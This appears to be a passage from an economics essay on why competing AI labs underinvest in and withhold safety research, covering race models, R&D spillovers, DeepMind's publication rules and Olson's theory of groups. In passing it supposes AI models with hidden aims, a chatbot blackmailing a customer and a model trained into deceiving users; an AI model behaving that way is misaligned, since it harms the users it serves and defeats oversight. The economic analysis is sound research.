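Competition gives AI labs more to lose by doing safety research. Researchers and computing power used for safety are unavailable for improving the next model, and a lab that falls behind loses customers.

In the example of Labs A to D, Lab A stopped spending at $50 million, where another dollar of research into hidden aims brought it exactly a dollar. Suppose each dollar of this research also delays Lab A's next model enough to shift a dollar of profit from Lab A to the other three labs. Another dollar of research must now bring Lab A two dollars to be worthwhile, so it stops at $25 million. The joint-profit benchmark is still $100 million, because the shift doesn't change the industry's total profit.

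Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this race. Most describe how labs trade caution for speed and don't address whether labs would pay for findings that rivals can use. A model's implications for shared research therefore depend on where it assumes safety comes from.

### Cutting precautions to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper about AI companies sharing enormous profits, restates it. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Each team's capability depends on its talent and money, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the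 world avoids a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team is as unhappy with a rival's safe victory as with a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with any safety level up to Δ / e. This limit is lower when the lead is narrow or enmity (e) is strong.

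Having more teams makes a narrow lead more likely. The table shows the model's results for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with e equal to 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Average chance of disaster if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows a rival is just behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team that doesn't know its own position can expect the same cut to improve its odds only slightly. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, found that information about rivals can also reduce the danger, because a team that learns it is far behind may give up.

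In this model, each team's precautions protect only the system it builds, and no team learns from another's work. The model therefore explains why a lab might skip safeguards it already knows how to use, but it explains less about safety research. The teams also choose only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield looked at what might persuade rivals to slow down in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which has no formal model. They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate on safety under five conditions:

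- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- It does badly if nobody cooperates.

Meeting one of these conditions is not always enough. A lab may dread an all-out race but join it anyway because being the only careful lab would ruin its business.

### Racing at an expected loss

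*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. When more firms split a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk rises.

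They also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how joining the race can be rational. Suppose a disaster would cost a lab $100 billion, and the other labs' racing already creates a 30% chance of one. If the lab joins, that chance rises to 31%, but the lab gains a 10% chance of winning a $50 billion prize. Its expected loss is $30 billion if it stays out and $26 billion if it joins, so it joins, even though it would be better off if nobody raced.

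Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can invest in both speed and safety. The Harris School article adds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too.

In this model, each firm devotes a share of its own resources to safety, which also benefits its rivals by reducing the risk of a disaster that would harm them all. This benefit is an externality of the kind discussed earlier, but rivals don't gain a finding they could use in their own systems.

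*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds a range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", where competitors deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect a loss. This region grows as the risk of catastrophe rises, so fear of catastrophe is not enough to stop the race.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons labs hurry. They compete for a commercial prize, and each ignores most of the danger its own speed creates for the others. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality.

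In the main version of the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps some value and one also wins the prize. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

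Slowing down reduces the danger because a lab learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability. But it also means spending longer with dangerous models, and the reduction in risk is what remains after subtracting this extra exposure. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces this total by at least

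N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25%, the first part is 0.75%. The labs together would accept a delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, but a lab acting alone requires three times as much because it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5%, bringing the total to about 8.3%.

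| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

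The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ so that this would be their best choice. At that value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 69 months and the 6% are results of the model, but they depend on these inputs.

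The share of the danger that comes from the prize is also uncertain. Making the prize independent of speed would remove 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if each lab already had to take into account all the danger it creates. The average is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 75%. If that chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality, the danger each lab creates but does not take into account, becomes the larger cause.

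Gan also looked at what happens if every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety research. Racing labs then raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the same safety share under a common rule on speed would bring it to 4.1%. Labs would also speed up if safety research became more productive. If each month of it taught them 25% more, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once labs sped up.

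If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the common rule would bring. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would move all of them forward together, so none could get ahead. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, they might publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. If the labs published only their safety findings, they would still be competing for the prize.

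In Gan's model, each racing lab builds up its own safety knowledge, and none of it spills over to the others. The computing power each lab gives to safety is fixed. If labs could choose the amount, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because the model assigns no value to serving customers. The model can therefore show why labs would leave too little time for safety research, but not that they would give it too little computing power. The common rule is a benchmark for the speed that maximizes the labs' joint profit, not social welfare.

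### When rivals slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can see its rival's progress and can change its own speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed, g, that is less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm goes above the threshold.

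A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If both firms "pace", meaning they advance together at the speed of safety (g, where racing speed is 1), each gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β) compared with racing. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g) × α, because its rival keeps racing and taking business from it. Whether the firms pace depends on how these two losses compare with the danger of racing.

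The table uses α = 2 and β = 1 from the paper's examples, and an invented disaster rate of 0.3 whenever capability is above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Growth lost if both slow down | Growth lost if one slows down alone | Result when the disaster rate is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both race |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both race or both pace |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both pace |

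In the first row, the danger is too small for pacing to be worth the lost growth, even if both firms slow down. In the last row, the danger is large enough for a firm to benefit from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The middle row has two equilibria, or situations in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen by itself.

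In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead can race ahead immediately or wait at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival will always race, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing, relative to its initial profit. The leader therefore races, although waiting would lower its payoff by only about 1.5%. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would wait. The example's parameter values, including a safety speed of 0.5, are illustrative and do not come from data on AI companies.

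Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because it lets cautious firms grow faster. When safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability, a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up half of its possible progress, but at nine-tenths of that speed it gives up only a tenth. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms get above the threshold more slowly. The gain from faster safe growth outweighs this effect as long as each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the one before. Even so, if the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

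Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the model, firms see a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a new AI model. A firm can use the delay to build a lead that its rival discovers too late. If the danger is low, firms don't pace, and if it is high enough, they can pace however long the delay is. In between, provided that the danger levels off well above the threshold, they can pace only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who monitor a lab's internal research could shorten the delay.

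Safety progress benefits both firms in this model, but neither pays for it. We can use the paper's formula for the value of pacing to see what would happen if they had to. With a discount rate of 3, as in the example above, if faster safety progress raises g from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of pacing rises from 0.40 to about 0.48 for each firm. This improvement is worth about 0.08 to each firm and about 0.15 to the two together. If it cost 0.10 in the same units, neither firm would pay for it alone, even though it would be worth more than it cost to the two together. They would therefore underfund the research that makes restraint easier.

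### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each developed an AI system but don't know whether it is safe. Each firm can release its system now or test it first and then decide whether to release it. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm pays for part of the damage before withdrawing it. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its system proves safe, even if its rival enters later.

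Firms test their systems in private, but everyone can see what happens after a release. Because AI systems are built in similar ways, one firm's experience is evidence about its rival's system. A firm can therefore learn from its rival's mistakes without bearing the consequences.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two invented cases in which the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Each number is a firm's expected profit over two periods, as a multiple of what a firm with a safe system and no competitor would earn in one period. An unsafe system costs its maker twice that one-period profit. In Case 1, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 40%, tests always detect the problem, and the firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market. In Case 2, the chance that they are unsafe is 45%, tests detect the problem 70% of the time, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market.

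| What the firm and its rival do | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Both test first | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Firm releases now, rival waits | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Firm waits, rival releases now | 0.06 | 0.22 |

In Case 1, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release untested systems and earn 0.20 each. They could have earned 0.30 each if both had tested first. In Case 2, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 0.05, although they would have earned 0.10 if both had released.

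Choi and colleagues find that premature release is more likely when the first firm to release has a larger advantage and when the systems are more similar. For a given first-mover advantage, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long as the chance that a system is unsafe rises. When that chance is high enough, they would not release early even if they coordinated.

Both kinds of mistake are judged by the firms' combined profit. When the potential harm to outsiders is large, society may do better if both firms test first, even in Case 2. Free-riding is then better for the public, because the information the firms are waiting for would come from an accident.

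This model comes closer to describing shared research than the others do, because safety information spills over to rivals. But a firm produces that information by releasing a product, and its test results stay private. The model does not include the option of funding a study and publishing the findings, which would give rivals similar information without exposing the public to an untested system.

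### Why the models disagree about competition

The models predict different effects from adding labs, partly because they treat resources and danger differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power but holds the industry's total danger constant at a given research share, so each lab accounts for less of it. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the overall risk still rises, because there are more places where something can go wrong. The other two models from 2026 have only two firms, so they can't show the effect of adding a third.

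Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but makes reckless racing more common in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The models differ in what happens to a competitor that slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it keeps earning profits, and two firms that both slow down can avoid the danger completely. In the other paper, the winner takes nearly everything and a competitor that falls behind faces certain doom, so it has little to lose by racing. Frontier labs are probably closer to the first case as long as customers can switch between several good models, and closer to the second if their leaders expect one winner to take control of the technology.

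Information about rivals increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors but makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's. Teams in the first model choose their safety level only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much caution to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting, so each has reason to stay slow if it knows its rival would notice it speeding up and respond.

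Labs also respond differently to better safety research in the two models. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger by the same proportion at every level of capability. Delay then prevents less harm, so labs speed up and lose part of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge raises the level of capability that firms can reach without danger, which makes restraint more profitable. A training method that makes every AI model somewhat less likely to misbehave is closer to Gan's assumption, while a test that reliably clears AI models up to a certain capability is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's. Funding such a test is therefore more likely to slow the race.

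## When a lab gains by publishing a safety finding

A lab that makes a safety finding can publish it for its rivals to use or keep it to itself, but most models of the race leave out this choice.

Rivals' use of the finding can benefit the lab by making an accident that would hurt the whole industry less likely. But publishing costs the lab its exclusivity profit, such as extra revenue from customers. The cost of the research doesn't matter at this point, because the lab has already spent the money. A lab that cares only about profit therefore publishes if

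gain from rivals' use > exclusivity profit

If publishing also helps the lab recruit researchers, that gain goes on the left-hand side.

### The rule in the running example

In the illustrative example of Labs A to D, the method for detecting hidden aims is worth $50 million to Lab A, the largest lab. Suppose that $30 million of this comes from checking Lab A's own models. The other $20 million comes from a lower risk of an accident at a rival, and Lab A gets it only if the rivals have the method. Suppose also that the research is a single project that costs $40 million.

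Lab A starts the research if the $30 million, plus the larger of the gain from rivals' use and the exclusivity profit, exceeds the $40 million cost. All amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Exclusivity profit | Gain from rivals' use | Net profit if Lab A publishes | Net profit if Lab A keeps the method | What Lab A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | −5 | Does the research and publishes |
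| 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | Does the research and keeps it |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | −5 | Does no research |
| 15 | 0 | −10 | 5 | Does the research and keeps it |

When rivals' use of the finding is worth $20 million to Lab A, the lab does the research at either level of exclusivity profit, but at the higher level it keeps the result to itself. When an accident at a rival would do Lab A no harm, the lab does the research only if the exclusivity profit covers the cost.

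Higher profits from exclusivity can therefore lead a lab to fund more research but share less of it. If rivals' use of the method is worth $20 million to Lab A and the exclusivity profit is $5 million, Lab A would pay up to $50 million for the method and would publish it. If the exclusivity profit is $30 million, it would pay up to $60 million and keep the method secret. A project costing $55 million would go ahead only with the higher exclusivity profit. A project costing $40 million would go ahead in either case, but Lab A would publish the results only if the exclusivity profit were $5 million.

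Secrecy can cost society far more than it earns the lab. Suppose 40% of the $900 million benefit to people outside the industry comes from checks on Lab A's models, and the exclusivity profit is money that rivals would otherwise have earned. The method is then worth $390 million to society if Lab A keeps it secret and $1,000 million if Lab A publishes it. But with an exclusivity profit of $30 million, Lab A gains only $10 million more from secrecy than from publishing, so a payment slightly above $10 million would persuade it to publish. The three rivals would gain $50 million from the method and could in principle make that payment, although know-how is hard to sell.

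### When findings leak to competitors

Economists have mostly studied research that reaches competitors whether or not the firm wants it to, which they call spillovers. In a 1984 paper on cost reduction and competition, Michael Spence pointed out that spillovers give each firm less reason to pay for research, because it also lowers competitors' costs. But he added that the industry also needs less research, because firms don't have to repeat each other's work. Subsidies can make up for the weaker incentive, so spillovers need not be bad for an industry.

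d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, asked whether two competing firms would do more research if they planned it together. In their model, each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own production cost by one dollar per item and its rival's by β dollars, where β is between 0 and 1. The firms can choose their research separately, or they can agree on the amounts that maximise their combined profit and then compete for customers as before.

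Whether firms that plan separately do too little research for their joint profit depends on whether the spillover, β, is above 0.5. A firm's research lowers its rival's production costs, but it also makes the firm a tougher competitor. The net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above 0.5, the research helps the rival, and the firms do too little because they ignore this benefit. When β is below 0.5, the research hurts the rival, and they do too much. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum corrected misprints that had obscured the result for small spillovers.

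The table applies the paper's formulas to invented values. Each number is the amount of research per firm, measured in dollars cut from that firm's own cost per item.

| Spillover (β) | Firms choose separately | Firms choose research jointly | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 37.8 |

Published safety methods are closer to the bottom row, because rivals can use most of what they contain. An agreement between labs to fund these methods jointly should increase spending on them. The same agreement could reduce spending on training recipes that rarely leak. Even in the bottom row, joint planning gets only about a third of the way to the best amount, which is calculated without counting benefits to people who are neither firms nor customers.

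Firms in this model can't choose how much of their research leaks. If they could, the formulas imply that neither would share its findings. Suppose each firm has already done 10 units of research, with the other values as in the table. Each earns 1,344 if both keep their findings secret and 1,600 if both share them completely. But if only one shares, it earns 1,111 and its rival earns 1,878. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping its findings secret, whatever the other does.

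Safety research can be different because a rival's improvement may also prevent an accident that would hurt both firms. With these numbers, sharing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the lower risk of such an accident is worth more than 278 to the firm that shares. This is the publish-or-keep rule, where the exclusivity profit is the competitive advantage the firm would lose by sharing.

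### Doing research in order to use other people's

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly to build absorptive capacity, the ability to use what others discover. A lab with no interpretability researchers, for example, would struggle to apply a new interpretability paper to its own models, even if the paper came with code.

Suppose Lab C could gain $40 million by making full use of its rivals' published safety research. Without safety researchers, it can use only a fifth of this work, worth $8 million. A team costing $10 million would let it use three-fifths, worth $24 million. The extra $16 million more than covers the cost of the team, even if the team never discovers anything. The team is worth more when rivals publish more, so spillovers can encourage a lab to spend on research as well as discourage it.

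Free-riding labs are therefore likely to spend something on safety research, whereas Labs B, C and D spend nothing in the simple calculation of the shortfall. But a team that Lab C hires to keep up with its rivals' papers may add little to what the field knows. Companies also seem to have other reasons to do research. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues note in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that US companies took up research when American universities were behind the scientific frontier and so had less to teach them.

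Rivals' absorptive capacity also affects whether Lab A gains by publishing. If rivals have only enough staff to use the method half as much, Lab A's gain from their use falls from $20 million to $10 million, and the $40 million project only breaks even. A lab worried about an accident elsewhere may therefore welcome competitors getting better at using its findings, whereas a company that makes ordinary products has reason to worry about it.

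### How companies respond when rivals use their science

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. Both Xerox and its rivals used research from its Palo Alto Research Center. Xerox made enough from the laser printer and similar inventions to recoup its investment, at least for a time, but discoveries it failed to commercialise often helped companies such as Apple and Microsoft.

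In a 2020 manuscript of their study, Arora and colleagues use data on 3,807 US manufacturers and about 800,000 scientific articles from 1980 to 2015. They treat a company's patent citing one of its own articles as a sign that the company used its research in an invention. They count a citation from another company's patent as a spillover, and weight it more heavily the more the two companies' markets overlap.

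Companies had a higher market value relative to their assets when their own patents cited more of their science, and a lower value when rivals' patents did. In a simple comparison, a company with 10% more citations from rivals later published about 0.7% fewer articles. This probably understates how much rivals' use deters research, because promising fields attract both research and citations. When Arora and colleagues used changes in tax credits to correct for this, much as Bloom and colleagues had done, the estimated drop in articles doubled to about 1.4%. They still don't claim to have proved that rivals' use causes companies to cut research.

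The number of articles per dollar of sales fell by about 60% over the period. Meanwhile, companies became more likely to cite corporate science in their patents, but citations by rivals grew by about 350%, compared with 150% for companies' citations of their own work. Arora and colleagues calculate that these changes could account for up to 40% of the fall in articles.

The study measures research by counting articles, so it can't distinguish a company that kept its findings secret from one that stopped doing research. The publish-or-keep rule separates these two problems for labs. National statistics suggest that companies did cut back on research, which fell from over 31% of the research and development they funded and carried out in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. But these statistics don't show how much of the drop in articles came from secrecy.

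The deterrent could be stronger for frontier labs than for these manufacturers, because frontier labs sell similar products to the same customers, whereas many of the outside citations came from companies that were not close competitors. It could also be weaker, because a frontier lab may gain when a rival uses its safety method, while a chemical company seldom gains much when a competitor uses its science.

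### Why labs might share safety findings but still do too little research

Labs probably have less reason to keep safety findings secret than capability findings. If one lab's chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, the customer can try a competitor's and see whether it does better. If the chatbot blackmails the customer, a competitor will find it hard to prove that its own model never would, because such failures are rare. The customer may give up on AI altogether. People can also recover from an unsolved problem more easily than from a catastrophe. For these reasons, a lab may profit little from keeping a safety method to itself, while rivals' use of it may protect the whole market.

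A lab that is willing to share its findings may still fund too little research. In the running example, suppose the exclusivity profit is $5 million and the research costs $60 million instead of $40 million. Lab A would publish the method if it already had it, but it won't pay for the research because it would get back only $50 million, even though the method is worth $1,000 million to everyone together.

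Trout similarly argues that a careless lab benefits from the good reputation of careful ones, because customers can judge the industry's reputation more easily than the safety of a particular product. He also expects labs to neglect exploratory safety research more than refinements of existing methods. Exploratory work tends to produce large spillovers, and a lab has to pay for it in advance, however many customers it later serves. If more labs divide the market, each has fewer customers over whom to spread that cost.

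The argument for sharing is weaker for some kinds of safety work. Customers quickly notice when a model refuses harmless requests, and they can easily check whether another model answers them. A lab that learns to avoid these refusals without helping criminals has an obvious selling point, and so a reason to keep its method secret. Trout likewise thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well.

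Some safety findings also reveal how a lab trained its model. To show that a particular training step led a model to deceive its users, researchers may have to describe the step, the data and how the model behaved before and after. A rival could use these details to make its own models more capable. Publishing can therefore hurt the lab beyond the profit it loses by no longer having the safety method to itself, so it may keep a finding secret even if the method alone would give it no advantage.

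Suppose publishing Lab A's method would reveal training details worth $12 million to it, and the exclusivity profit is $5 million. If Lab A already had the method, it would still publish, because the $20 million gain from rivals' use exceeds the $17 million it would lose. But it wouldn't start the $40 million project in the first place, because it would lose $2 million overall if it published and $5 million if it didn't. The fear of giving away training details can therefore prevent research as well as delay papers. Lab A might avoid this by publishing the method without the details, provided that rivals could still use it and outsiders could still check the results.

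### Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (excerpt in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's large language models.

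An embargo can earn a lab more than either immediate publication or permanent secrecy. Suppose the method in the running example stays useful for four years, rivals' use of it is worth $5 million a year to Lab A, and Lab A earns an exclusivity profit of $15 million a year for the first two years, after which customers stop paying extra. Leaving aside what the method does for its own models, Lab A earns $20 million if it publishes at once, $30 million if it never publishes, and $40 million if it publishes after two years. The two-year delay would deprive outsiders of $270 million, half of the $540 million benefit they would have received from rivals' use if Lab A had published at once.

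The reported embargo covered papers that might help competitors, not safety papers as such. But some of the work DeepMind reportedly held back was close to safety research. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it included findings that Google's own models performed worse than others and findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind entirely blocked some papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models. Research on how a current model misbehaves could easily fall under such a restriction, especially if it reveals how DeepMind trained the model.

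These accounts all rely on the same newspaper report, and they don't show how many safety papers DeepMind delayed or blocked, if any. Protecting trade secrets doesn't by itself explain why the work on OpenAI's models went unpublished, because a paper about a competitor's flaws reveals little about Google's own methods. Managers may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in Gemini.

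A later dispute concerned safety reports, a different kind of disclosure that shows outsiders how a model performed in safety tests. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called on Google to publish such reports on a fixed timetable (Fortune, 2025). A safety report may contain nothing that a rival could use to make its own models safer, so a lab can be late with these reports and still publish its safety research promptly.

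The evidence about the publication rules dates from spring 2025 and doesn't show how DeepMind has applied them since. Google's competitive position has also changed. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed rival models in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind the leading US models on tests of intelligence and coding, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed two release dates, according to Fortune (2026). Falling behind may make managers more reluctant to help competitors, but it may also leave DeepMind with fewer findings its rivals would want.

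## When one lab will pay for research that all can use

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why one member of a group will sometimes pay for something that all the members can use, and why large groups usually go without it.

### Olson's theory of groups

Suppose a shared good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member gets a fraction F of that value. The member gains by paying the entire cost if

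F > C / V

This means the member's own benefit, F × V, is larger than the cost. In the running example, a method for detecting hidden aims is worth $100 million to the four labs together, and half of that goes to Lab A. Lab A therefore gains by paying for the whole project if the project costs less than $50 million.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for the whole good by itself. He called it "intermediate" if no member would, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether the others contribute. An intermediate group may get the good, but only with some coordination. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices what any one member contributes, so nobody has a reason to contribute.

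The four labs are a privileged group when the research is cheap and an intermediate group when it is expensive. People outside the industry are a latent group. The method is worth $900 million to them in total, but if 300 million people share this equally, each gains $3, and no single $3 contribution would decide whether the research goes ahead.

Olson thought a latent group would act only if its members faced "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether each member contributes. For example, a government can fine people who don't pay their taxes, and a trade body can reserve its data for companies that share theirs.

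Olson expected larger groups to do worse because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any one member or small subgroup is less likely to gain enough to pay, and the group costs more to organise. His argument is strongest when new members reduce what existing members gain. Suppose a fifth lab enters the market and would also gain $15 million from the method. If Lab A still gains $50 million, it will pay for the same projects as before. But if the newcomer takes so many customers that Lab A's gain falls to $35 million, Lab A will no longer pay for a $40 million project, and no other lab gains enough to fund it alone.

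He also expected groups with unequal members to do better. If each of the four labs gained $25 million from the method, the total gain would still be $100 million, but none would pay for the $40 million project alone.

### Who pays at each cost

In this illustration, the method is worth $50 million to Lab A, $20 million to Lab B, and $15 million each to Labs C and D. The table shows who would pay for the research if the labs publish the method and earn no profit from exclusivity.

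| Cost of the project ($ million) | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 | Any of the four labs alone |
| 15 to 20 | Lab A or Lab B alone |
| 20 to 50 | Lab A alone |
| 50 to 100 | The labs together, if they can agree |
| 100 to 1,000 | Outside funders, perhaps with help from the labs |
| More than 1,000 | Nobody, because the method is not worth the cost |

When several labs would each be willing to fund a project alone, they may all wait for another lab to do it. Suppose the project costs $10 million and each lab has one chance to fund it. Lab A would be $40 million better off after paying, so it waits only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that another lab will pay. Lab D would be only $5 million better off after paying, so it waits if it puts that chance above a third. Lab A is therefore the most likely to pay. Olson accepted that a privileged group could go without the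 good because every member was waiting, but he didn't expect all of them to keep making that mistake.

Agreements between labs can fail in two ways. If the project costs $80 million, the labs could split the bill in proportion to their benefits, with Lab A paying $40 million, Lab B $16 million, and Labs C and D $12 million each. Every lab would gain. But if Lab D refuses to pay, the other three would still receive $85 million in benefits, so they may go ahead and let Lab D use the method for free. If Lab C also refuses, Labs A and B would receive only $70 million, which is less than the cost, and the project fails.

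If the project costs $95 million, it needs all four labs, so none can free-ride. But each lab can threaten to leave unless the others pay part of its share. The labs also gain only $5 million in total, so they won't reach a deal if lawyers and negotiations cost $6 million. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter labs from collaborating on safety even when doing so would be beneficial.

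If the research costs $300 million, the labs together would contribute at most $100 million, so outside funders must provide at least $200 million. The public would gain more than enough to justify that spending, but as a latent group it is unlikely to raise the money voluntarily. The money would probably have to come from a government or a wealthy donor.

### Why Lab A still buys too little research

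If the method costs exactly $40 million and Lab A pays for it, there is no shortfall. But a lab usually has to decide how much to spend on a search that may fail. Suppose each research team costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of finding the method. The teams work independently, and they must all start now because the labs need the method for their next models.

The second team raises the chance of success from 30% to 51%, which is worth $10.5 million to Lab A. A third would add another 15 percentage points, worth only about $7 million, so Lab A stops at two. The other labs gain less from success than Lab A does, so they don't fund a third team either.

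| Who chooses | Value of the method ($ million) | Teams funded | Chance of finding the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A alone | 50 | 2 | 51% |
| The four labs jointly | 100 | 4 | 76% |
| Society | 1,000 | 10 | 97% |

Lab A pays the whole $20 million but expects to gain less than any of its rivals. Its expected gain after paying for the research is $5.5 million, compared with $10.2 million for Lab B and about $7.7 million each for Labs C and D. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he didn't mean it as a moral criticism. Lab A can't easily make the others pay by threatening to stop, because it would lose more than they would.

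In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) predicted the same pattern among allied countries. They expected alliances to spend too little overall and larger members to pay more than a proportional share, and supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations.

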